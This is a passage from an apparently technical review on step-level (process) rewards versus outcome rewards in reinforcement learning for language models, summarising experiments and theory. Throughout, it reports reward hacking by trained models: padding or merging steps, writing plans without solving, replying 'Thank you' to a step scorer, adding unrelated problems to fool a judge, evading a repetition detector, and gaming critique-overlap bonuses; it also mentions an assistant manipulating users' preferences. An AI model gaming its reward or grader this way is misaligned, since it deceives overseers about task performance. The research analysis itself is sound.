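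A more accurate scorer would not have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues tried twelve versions of the one-step score that weighed confidence and evidence differently, and each broke the ordering condition at between 37.6% and 52.4% of the points. A version that calculated the exact probability of each target had the lowest rate.

But the one-step models never received the outcome reward, so the experiment shows what happens when step scores replace that reward. Adding a small step bonus to the outcome reward might do much less harm.

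### Giving a step credit for later progress

Wu and colleagues then kept the exact version of the score and changed only how much credit an action received for later scores. With a credit discount of $\gamma = 0$, an action gets only its own score, while with $\gamma = 1$ it also gets full credit for all later scores.

At $\gamma = 1$, the scores add up to the final confidence, after a penalty for the calls, minus the initial confidence. Because the confidence is an accurate probability, this total equals the expected outcome minus a constant. The same cancellation makes progress scores safe, and it depends on counting later progress in full.

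Suppose the tool that sorts the targets into pairs gains 0.05 and makes possible a second call that gains 0.30, while a shortcut gains 0.20 with no further gain after it. The first plan has the higher return only if $0.05 + 0.30\gamma$ exceeds 0.20, which requires $\gamma$ above 0.5. Other situations have other thresholds, which is why the models changed gradually as $\gamma$ increased. The last column of this table gives the average score on the task, and the other columns cover the 1,024 points where Bayes DP and KG clearly disagree.

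| Credit discount γ | Points that broke the ordering condition | Agreed with Bayes DP | Agreed with KG | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.50 | 82% | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.70 | 47% | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.90 | 6% | 84.3% | 11.4% | 0.748 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0% | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

As $\gamma$ rose from 0.50 to 0.70, the models switched from mostly KG's choices to mostly Bayes DP's, and the share of violations fell below half. The violations disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising $\gamma$ further hardly changed the models. Chance or a bad scorer could not easily explain this close match between the calculated optimum and the trained behaviour, because the scores were the same throughout.

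The exact threshold depends on the situations tested. On the broader set of 4,096 points, the last violations disappeared between 0.98 and 0.99. Some of the remaining differences in value were as small as 0.000014, so rounding errors could affect that result. These near-ties made little difference to the average task score.

### The same test with a pretrained language model

Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompt described the targets and tools in ordinary sentences with invented names, and the model chose an action by replying with one letter.

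After training on outcomes, the model was closer to Bayes DP (a distance of 0.131) than to KG (0.191). After training on the one-step reward, it was closer to KG (0.114) than to Bayes DP (0.268). The same pattern held when the experimenters reworded the prompts. When they attached the descriptions to the wrong tools, every model was at least 0.67 from both policies, so the models had been using the content of the descriptions.

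The contrast is weaker for the language model than for the small transformers. The outcome-trained language model was about three times as far from Bayes DP as its smaller counterpart, and Wu and colleagues did not train a language model with the outcome-preserving reward. They also caution that they wrote the scoring rules by hand, gave the model the tools' probabilities in the prompt and restricted it to a fixed list of actions. Their results therefore don't show how a learned scorer's errors would affect an agent on an open-ended task.

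### Repeated steps and unfinished solutions

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained language models on maths problems with an outcome reward plus scores from learned reward models, including PRMs. These reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, but adding their scores during training sometimes gave worse results than the outcome reward alone. The language models had learned to raise their total score by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Summing step scores rewards this repetition even when every label is right.

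Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that limit the total. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scored 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scored 0.1 loses 0.8, so extra steps can't add points. "Delta" uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most scores cancel when the differences are added up over a solution. With a suitable choice of reward, training improved all the models they tested, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Neither repair gives every solution the same total, so either could still change which correct solution is best.

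Cheng and colleagues tested summation more directly by combining the same PRM's scores in two ways. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores, the model's performance collapsed at training step 25, even in a version that also used an answer key for a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. With the minimum-based objective described earlier, training with the same PRM stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

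The PRM's scores were not obviously wrong, since a sensible plan contains no error and the failed calculations did. The comparison therefore suggests that summing the scores, and not just poor scoring, led training to favour unfinished solutions. It is less clean than the tool-selection experiment, because changing from a sum to a minimum also makes the rewards much smaller, and Cheng and colleagues note that smaller rewards themselves help to stabilise training.

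The minimum only delayed the trouble when the model trained on step scores alone. At step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. A PRM of this type reads from left to right and judges each step without knowing what comes next, so it gave these replies high scores. This time the scorer was at fault, because it preferred an empty reply to a real attempt at the problem. Cheng and colleagues found the problem in every run that used only the PRM, and they found that an answer key for a tenth of the problems prevented it. (They also saw models put a whole solution into one step, but this came from the baseline they subtracted from the rewards and not from the scores themselves.)

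Another run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, failed in a different way. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, and an answer key for a tenth of the problems. Until step 360, the responses that the answer checker accepted were reasonably short and free of heavy repetition. At step 361, some of the accepted responses were long and very repetitive, and training collapsed at step 365.

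Cheng and colleagues blame these responses because accepting them rewarded the model for repeating itself. The PRM failed to penalize the repetition because its training data contained nothing similar. They tried giving a reward of zero to any response that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

Reward and accuracy both fell in this collapse, so the model was not simply moving towards a new optimum. A few misleading rewards seem to have triggered updates that damaged the model. The doubled step scores may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

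### Changing what counts as a step

A model that sets its own step boundaries can also change its score by dividing the same work differently. *ScalePRM* reports this in a experiment where the model in training, again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, marked its steps with tags. The scorer wrote an explanation before judging each step, then judged the whole solution.

In the run that averaged the step labels, the model produced the needless sub-steps mentioned earlier. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later.

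Another method, Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. It scores each correct step as +1 and each wrong step as −1, then divides each score by the number of steps in the solution. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the model learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of tags. A solution with nine correct steps and one wrong one has a total step score of 0.8. If the model merges all ten into one step and the scorer misses the error, the total rises to 1.

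This doesn't explain why a model would merge steps that are all correct, because their scores add up to 1 however many steps there are. The preference for fewer steps must come from later processing, which subtracts an average from each step's score and so deducts more from solutions with more steps.

*ScalePRM* compares these methods on the MATH-500 test and two years of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The model averaged about 29.7% before reinforcement learning.

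| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selective Advantage | 44.0% |
| Global Step-Reward | 41.2% |
| The scorer's final verdict only | 41.1% |
| Answer key | 38% |

The method that averaged the step labels did worst of the four that used the scorer. Selective Advantage gives credit to correct steps in solutions that did better than their group, gives blame to wrong steps in solutions that did worse, and ignores the other steps. It scored about 3 points higher than training on the final verdict alone, which suggests that the step labels helped. But without a penalty on the number of steps, its solutions kept getting longer. The scorer found few errors in long solutions, so almost every step in a successful one received credit.

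The advantage over the answer key is limited evidence about step scores, because a run that used only the scorer's final verdict, with no separate reward for each step, also beat the answer key. The tests are also small. In *ScalePRM*'s detailed results, the final-verdict run scored 30.0% on the 2024 AIME and the answer-key run scored 26.7%, a difference of one question out of 30.

The most dramatic failure in *ScalePRM* also occurred without step rewards, when the reward was the scorer's final verdict and the trainers did not check the format of the response. Models learned to add an unrelated problem that they could solve. The scorer judged the added problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. This happened within 50 to 100 training steps with scorers that judged the solution steps before giving a verdict, and after about 400 with one that gave only a verdict.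 A learned judge of outcomes can therefore fail as badly as a learned judge of steps. The trainers fixed the problem by requiring exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

### Rewarding explanations that match human ones

Step scores can also apply to a model that judges other models' work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better response. With only two options, a model can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. Several leading models did so in roughly 20% to 30% of the cases where they chose correctly, and one smaller model did so in 44%.

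Wang and colleagues gave the model a bonus when its critique made the same main points as a human critique, but only if it also chose the right response. A good critique therefore could not make up for a wrong choice. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, chose the better response more often when trained with the bonus than without it, and the advantage was stable after about 70 training steps.

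Of the similarity measures Wang and colleagues compared on 49 hand-labelled examples, the most accurate was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. It agreed with the hand labels 94% of the time when the most expensive grader calculated it. But they rejected it because it tended to cause reward hacking in training. Recall doesn't penalise extra points, so if a human makes three points, a model can list those three along with seventeen irrelevant ones and still have perfect recall.

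They used the F1 score instead, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match the human's). The list of twenty has a precision of 15% and an F1 score of 0.26, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus.

An F1 score can still reward repetition if the grader counts identical critiques separately. Suppose the human makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 50%, precision is 25% and the F1 score is 0.33. If the model writes the matching critique nine times and keeps the other three, precision rises to 75% and the F1 score to 0.6. The model would get the bonus without finding anything new, so a trainer would need to remove duplicates before scoring. As with recall, this flaw might never show up in tests on ordinary critiques, because it appears only when a model is rewarded for exploiting it.

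### Runs where step scores helped

The minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues also provides some of the best evidence for step scores. They trained each of three models in three ways: with an answer key for every problem, with step scores alone, and with step scores plus an answer key for a tenth of the problems. These are the average accuracies on five maths tests.

| Model | Before training | Answer key only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answers |
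|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone worked about as well as a full answer key, and using both worked best for all three models. Training with step scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. *rePIRL* (2026) also reported gains from step scores alone.

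The largest gain in the table is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the combination beat the answer key by 5 points on average. But 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, a 40-question test where it got nine more questions right. The improvement for Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more convincing, because accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on four of the five tests. Cheng and colleagues also report results for the best saved version of each model, which tends to make the figures somewhat optimistic.

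That choice matters most for the runs with step scores alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B achieved its good result before it began to reply with "Thank you". It had improved while moving towards an optimum that did not require solving anything. So a good result from a limited training run does not show that the step scores preserved the optimal policy.

PRIME derives its step scores from a model's own probabilities and keeps updating its scorer with correct and incorrect final answers during training. Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME needed 40% as many training steps as an outcome reward to reach the same training reward, and that its final reward was 6.9% higher. This is good evidence that PRIME learns faster, but it doesn't show much difference in final ability. Cheng and colleagues measured the released PRIME model at 48.9% and their own run with only an answer key at 48.3%. *ScalePRM* reported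 43.6% for PRIME and 43.9% for the answer-key run on a different set of tests. These runs used different training data, so such small differences can't show which method is better.

### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

The best-known case against step scores comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. Guo and colleagues list process reward models (PRMs) among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label steps on the necessary scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent it would need more computing power and complicate training. They still thought PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth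 the extra computation in large-scale training.

A step is still hard to define when the model sets the boundaries itself, as the split and merged solutions in *ScalePRM* show. It is easier to define for an assistant that uses tools, because each tool call is a natural step.

Step labels have become cheaper. *ScalePRM* uses a model to check each solution sixteen times, without an answer key, and labels each step by majority vote. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. The vote was still wrong on about one step in nine, even though a careful checker can usually tell whether a step in maths is right.

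The concern about reward hacking has held up best. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on a PRM alone led to reward hacking, although they could prevent it with a small number of known answers. The need for retraining has held up too. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the critique bonus where no human critique was available. It stayed accurate when they kept updating it on examples with human critiques, but when they left it fixed, its accuracy gradually declined as the model in training began to write different critiques.

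As of 2026, DeepSeek's judgement of step scores looks too broad, but it seems sound for a fixed scorer with no other check on the result. It is still unclear whether the benefits justify the cost in a very large training run, because the models in *ScalePRM* and in Cheng and colleagues' work had at most 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek-R1.

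## Can step rewards change what training produces when the optimal policy stays the same?

Step rewards can change what training produces even when the optimal policy stays the same. In one set of experiments, they reduced an agent's task completion rate from almost half to zero. The invariance theorem is about how policies rank by expected return. It doesn't cover the update rule, which estimates an improvement from a few sampled responses and often rescales their rewards first.

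### When shaping changes only the noise

REINFORCE, in its textbook form, changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. As shown earlier, potential-based step rewards lower the return from step $t$ by $\Phi(s_t)$, whichever action the model takes. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1, so this amount cancels on average:

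$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\Phi(s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = 0$$

The average update is therefore the same with or without shaping. Researchers use the term *baseline* for a number subtracted from the return in this way. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the same cancellation to the average reward that GRPO subtracts.

A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. Suppose a model can open a proof in two equally likely ways, and each leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Neither opening should gain probability. Without a baseline, the model tries one opening, usually succeeds, and the update makes that opening more likely. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 gives a success a weight of 0.1 and a failure a weight of −0.9. The average squared size of these weights falls from 0.90 to 0.09, so the model drifts much less at random.

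A trainer can use step scores as the baseline, subtracting a PRM's estimated chance of success from the final outcome instead of adding it to the reward. Errors in the PRM then do much less damage. Suppose the PRM overrates polished working by 0.3. If the trainer sums its scores, the model gets an extra 0.3 reward for each polished step. With the scores as a baseline, the same error lowers the weight of every possible next step by 0.3, which may add noise but favours none of them.

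PPO's value model plays this role when the trainer compares its estimates with the actual outcome. Many trainers also replace part of the actual outcome with the value model's later estimates. This reduces noise further, but errors in those estimates can push the update in the wrong direction.

### A baseline that charges for each step

The cancellation works only if the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the action. Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline that broke this rule. For each response, they took the average step score of the other responses to the same prompt and subtracted it from every step's score.

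Suppose this average is 0.3 and three responses have one, three and nine steps, each with a total step score of 0.9. Their advantages at the first step are $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ and $0.9 - 2.7 = -1.8$. The models learned to write the entire solution as one step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to check.

This baseline is in effect a step reward of −0.3. Its total depends on the number of steps, so it changes the training objective by adding an unintended reward for brevity. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the same average from the return at every token, regardless of how many steps remained.

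### Dividing by the spread of the group

When the only reward is pass or fail on the outcome, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the size of the update for a problem but not its direction. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it doubles the update for a problem the model solves half the time and makes the update about 4.6 times larger for one it solves 5% of the time.

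Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the spread is useful because the training objective curves less sharply for problems with a small spread, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps on them. They prove that this makes training converge faster on average when problems vary enough in difficulty and don't interfere with one another. In their experiments, it helped models with 1.5 billion parameters but made no measurable difference at 7 billion.

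When every attempt at a problem fails, any differences within the group come from the step scores. Let $C$ be the reward that all the failed attempts share, $s_i$ the total step score of attempt $i$, and $\lambda$ the weight on the step scores. The return is $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, and the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

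Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight $\lambda$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

For example, suppose that four failed attempts have total step scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, and their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the rewards are a tenth as large, but the advantages are the same. If the first attempt had succeeded and earned another 10 points, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ the standard deviation of the rewards would have been about 4.3, and the gap between the last two attempts' advantages would have shrunk from 1.41 to 0.005.

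Lowering the weight on step scores stops them from overriding the outcome in the optimal policy. But in a group where every attempt fails, lowering the weight doesn't change the update until the weighted step scores vary so little that $\epsilon$ or some other small term in the reward dominates the spread.

### The dark room

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, Wang tested this with agents that received a small reward for getting better at predicting what they would see next. The title refers to a neuroscience puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

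The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted its location, whether it would see any objects, and the state of any container. A program compared the prediction with the next observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ from 0 to 1. The step reward was $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. These changes telescope, so over an episode they add up to

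$$\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Completing the task earned 10 points.

The study covers 74 training runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Eleven runs kept the prediction reward and GRPO's usual normalisation throughout, and all eleven collapsed. In a synthetic environment where the model rarely succeeded initially, training stalled instead. On ALFWorld, the collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly, used all 50 steps and never completed a task.

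Wang describes a feedback loop that lowers the success rate. Early in training, many groups contain only failures, so the normalised prediction reward determines their updates. The agent drifts towards familiar, predictable situations and succeeds less often, which produces more groups with only failures. In one run, the share of such groups rose to 100% as the success rate reached zero.

The results of the runs match the algebra well. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages in failed groups were about 7, 9 and 7, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Training collapsed with groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts, after 85, 135 and 80 steps respectively.

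Advantages this large also show that the software calculated the spread across individual steps rather than across the four attempts. Among $n$ values, none can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. That limit is 1.5 for four values but about 14 for 200. The program had pooled up to 50 steps from each attempt and treated every step as a separate sample with its own reward. A later fall in prediction accuracy therefore didn't cancel an earlier rise, as it would have in the episode total. The bound of 0.1 on that total didn't prevent such large advantages, because the program never divided by the spread of the totals.

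The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 ALFWorld games. The 95% interval for most single runs is about ±8 points, not counting any variation between training runs.

| Training method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, three runs | 42.9%, 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Prediction reward, two runs | 0.7%, 0.0% |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 40.7% |
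| Prediction reward, without dividing by the spread | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the spread | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, and so did removing the groups in which every attempt failed. The prediction reward did not produce a measurable gain in either case. Results from other algorithms fit the same explanation, although each algorithm was tested in a single run. Training also collapsed with GiGPO, which divides by the spread within a group, but not with PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, which don't.

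Timing also mattered. When Wang trained an already collapsed run for another 50 steps without the division, the agent still never succeeded, so the reward for success gave it nothing to learn from. In another run, Wang reduced the prediction reward to zero early on, while performance was still rising, and the agent avoided the collapse.

### Did the optimal policy stay the same?

The invariance theorem doesn't strictly apply to this reward because, as Wang notes, the potential scores the policy's own predictions and so depends on the policy. If the written predictions are instead counted as part of the history, the potential is a fixed function of the history, but the theorem still doesn't strictly apply because the potential isn't zero at the end of the episode. Either way, the step reward could change which of several nearly equal policies is best.

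The step rewards could not make constant failure optimal, though, because they change the expected return of any policy by at most 0.1. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore within 0.2 points of the best possible task return, which is equivalent to 2 percentage points of success. Ordinary GRPO completed about 44% of the tasks, worth about 4.4 points before small deductions for invalid actions, so the collapsed agents were far from optimal on the reward they trained on. They also earned little for prediction, because their accuracy had stopped improving.

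The study does not establish whether a reward that fully satisfies the theorem would cause the same collapse. The algebra suggests that it might when the software pools individual steps, because their rewards can vary even if every episode has the same total. If the software normalised whole-episode totals instead, equal totals would cancel before the division and the step rewards would have no effect. Wang did not compare the two methods.

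A control used random step rewards that varied as much as the prediction rewards but that the agent couldn't influence. Success in the validation games during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, but the agent did not collapse completely. So amplified noise is harmful by itself, but the full collapse seems to require a signal that the agent can learn to exploit.

The cause of the collapse is also somewhat uncertain. The agents lost 0.1 points for invalid actions, as much as the largest possible total prediction reward, and Wang did not record how much each term contributed to the spread. The advantages stayed the same at different weights, but this doesn't show which term was responsible, because $\lambda$ also disappears if the penalty dominates. Ordinary GRPO had the same penalty and never collapsed, which is better evidence that the penalty alone was not the cause.

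Wang published cryptographic hashes of the predictions before the runs finished, so others can check that they weren't changed afterwards. Some of the predictions were wrong. For example, Wang expected the smallest model to collapse first and the largest last, but the success rate fell to zero at step 30 for the smallest, step 65 for the largest and step 85 for the middle one. Most configurations were run only once, all used models from one family, and training lasted a quarter of the usual length. The main result is still convincing, because it recurred in eleven runs and disappeared when Wang changed a single setting.

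### The same information without a reward

Wang also went back to rewarding only task success and trained the predictions with an additional loss. After each ordinary update, this loss trained the model to write the correct description of its next observation. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model completed 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% of the tasks. The average was 59.5%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO.

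The agent's improvement apparently came from additional training on text of almost any kind, rather than from learning how its environment works. Correct predictions added nothing measurable. Wang ran placebo tests in which the descriptions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the situations, and two of these runs scored 81.4% and 67.9%. Another placebo run, trained to write random vocabulary in the same format, scored 87.1%. Going over the ordinary training data twice, with no additional text, gave only 48.6%.

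These gains were not reliable elsewhere. In a simulated online shop, one run with correct descriptions finished 3 points above its baseline and another finished 14 points below. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs with correct descriptions collapsed, while the third completed 85% of the tasks. So this is not a generally safe replacement for step rewards. But the placebo results show that when adding step-level feedback improves training, the content of the feedback may not be the reason.

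### When weak openings lose probability

Another explanation of collapse concerns runs in which step scores replace the outcome reward. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these runs fail because the opening of a response often scores below average. Suppose that the first twenty tokens have an average advantage of −0.1 and the next token has an advantage of 1. The opening's advantages sum to −2, which outweighs the 1 from the next token, so the whole passage becomes less likely. The model then produces the good token less often, because training has suppressed the opening that leads to it.

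This can happen even with accurate scores, because a dull but necessary set-up gets no credit for the good steps that follow.

Ding and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They support it by reporting that a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on process advantages alone wrote shorter and shorter responses and eventually produced meaningless strings, but they give no measurements. The run also doesn't show whether the update was faulty or the optimum had changed. There was no outcome reward, and the PRM may have scored short strings highest, as happened when other models learned to reply with "Thank you".

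The PRPO method adds the outcome advantage to the process advantage of every token, so tokens in a successful response gain credit even if their own scores are low. On the MATH test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 64.4% accuracy with PRPO and 61.2% with GRPO, and a model with 7 billion reached 72.0% and 69.8%, respectively.

The result depended heavily on where PRPO divided the response. It normally starts new segments where the model is most uncertain about the next token. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 29.8% with evenly spaced divisions and to 2.4% with random ones. The outcome reward was the same in all three versions, so adding it did not by itself prevent the process scores from harming training.

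### How much faster can a model learn?

The benefit of step scores is also clearest when training is limited. In Wang's runs without the division, the agent with the prediction reward improved about 20 steps sooner than the agent without it and finished at about the same level, though this was a single pair of runs.

Cutting the number of training steps reduces training time by a smaller proportion, because scoring makes each step slower. In the *PRPO* experiments, a training step took 46.8 seconds without a PRM and 80.8 seconds with one. With the same slowdown, a run that needed only 30% as many steps, as Cheng and colleagues reported, would still take about 52% as long.

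In theory, the saving can be much larger. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model that must write the one correct response to each prompt. The response has $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ possibilities. An outcome reward shows only whether the whole response is correct, while a process reward shows after each token whether the response so far is correct. The correct response has the highest total under both rewards, so the optimal policy is the same.

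In the worst case, the number of reward checks needed is proportional to $k^N$ when learning from outcomes and to $Nk$ when learning from process rewards. Both totals also depend on the accuracy required and on how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. Similarly, opening a combination lock with four digits ($N = 4$, $k = 10$) may take 10,000 attempts if you learn only whether the whole combination is right, but at most 40 if the lock clicks at each correct digit.

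Training with outcome rewards needs exponentially many attempts when the starting model has almost no chance of writing the right response. If the model succeeds with probability $\alpha$, it needs roughly $1/\alpha$ attempts to find a success, and training can then use outcome rewards to improve it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that is about ten attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no learner that relies on outcome rewards and the same starting model can do substantially better.

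Jia and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They proved that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Their learner receives a fixed set of episodes, each labelled with its total reward, and fits a reward for every step. The number of episodes it needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to

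$$\frac{H^3\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how well the data cover the behaviour of other policies. It is the largest factor by which any policy under consideration could visit a state and take a particular action more often than the policy that collected the data. (The number also depends on how many reward functions the learner considers.)

The two results differ mainly in whether the learner already has good examples. Suppose a robot can be in 10 positions at each of 20 steps, with 10 possible moves from each position. If the data cover every combination of position and move equally, $C$ is at most 100, because many routes pass through the same position. In text, different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state, so 20 tokens with 10 choices each produce $10^{20}$ separate states, and $C$ would be $10^{20}$ for data written at random. Jia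 and colleagues acknowledge that for text written token by token, their measure of coverage reduces to coverage of whole responses.

For a policy that always writes the correct response, $C$ is then at least $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the data-collecting policy writes it. The same quantity makes outcome rewards hard to learn from in the 2026 result, so the two theorems are compatible. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of labelling data that already include good behaviour. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study how a learner can find good behaviour in the first place. Their process reward helps because the learner can test one token and keep it if it is right before moving on to the next.

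That search also depends on a checker that never makes a mistake. A checker that judged each partial response correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would approve a correct 20-token response at every token only about 36% of the time.

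## When is changing the optimal policy the purpose of step-level feedback?

A developer who trusts the outcome score wants step rewards to leave the optimal policy unchanged. But if the score omits something people care about, the policy that maximizes it may be one that nobody wants. For example, a travel assistant might produce better itineraries if it reads private email without permission. Step feedback is useful in such cases because it can change which policy is optimal.

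### The argument for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case in an essay for the research organisation Ought (2022). In some systems, they write, developers tune the parts according to final results, while in others people approve each part because they understand what it does. A system of the second type might investigate whether iron supplements help by clarifying the question, searching for papers, discarding studies with a high risk of bias and summarising the rest. People could check each stage without knowing the right answer.

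This argument assumes that outcome measures are incomplete. Sometimes there is no usable measure, as when a forecast about a vaccine can't be scored for thirty years. In other cases the measure covers only part of what matters. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that maximises user satisfaction by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers can improve the measure, for instance by penalising manipulation, but only for faults they can detect. Uesato and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably tell whether a system had changed its users' preferences, so this approach might fix only the obvious faults.

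People must also be better at judging steps than at judging distant results. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Chip design is a counterexample, because software can measure a layout's power use and area, but judging individual design decisions takes detailed expertise. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. This seems right, although process feedback won't help much if people can't judge the steps either.

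Finally, the argument assumes that a capable model will find whatever the outcome measure misses, but a model can also exploit a step grader, as the maths models that learned to reply "Thank you" did. This objection is strongest when the trainer adds up the rewards across steps, because the model can then use one step to raise a later step's score. It is weaker if each step is rewarded only for its own approval, although the model can still fool the grader within a single step.

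Even if the argument is correct, developers may not act on it. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final results can almost always improve any single measure of those results, so developers are under constant pressure to train that way. OpenAI was more hopeful in 2023, reporting a "negative alignment tax" in maths, where the safer method also performed better. That evidence came from choosing among finished solutions, and OpenAI did not know whether it would extend beyond maths. The makers of Elicit, a research assistant that began at Ought, say they do use process supervision.

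### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A final-answer check gives the same reward to a sound solution and to one that reaches the right answer despite a mistake, so both are optimal. Step feedback can give the sound solution a higher reward without reducing accuracy.

Uesato and colleagues give an example of a right answer with mistakes in the working. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated six masks a day and gave the right final answer, 12, but in between it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

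"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" compared types of feedback by training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and then trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Some versions also used a reward model trained on either final answers or human labels marking the first major mistake.

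On the test problems, the model again wrote 96 solutions. Either a majority vote or a reward model determined the final answer and the solution to keep. Two people then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions with right answers from each version. The fourth column of this table averages their judgements, and the last column counts only solutions that both marked as flawed.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Flawed solutions among right answers | Flawed according to both people |
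|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Own solutions, selected by an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
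| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong answers, but the model that imitated human solutions produced far fewer flawed solutions. This supports process supervision in a broad sense, but it is weaker evidence for step rewards, because the imitating model also learned from hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem.

When Uesato and colleagues trained the imitating model further by rewarding right answers, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. The rate of flawed solutions went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a statistically significant change. This fits a tie, in which the outcome reward neither favours nor removes bad reasoning.

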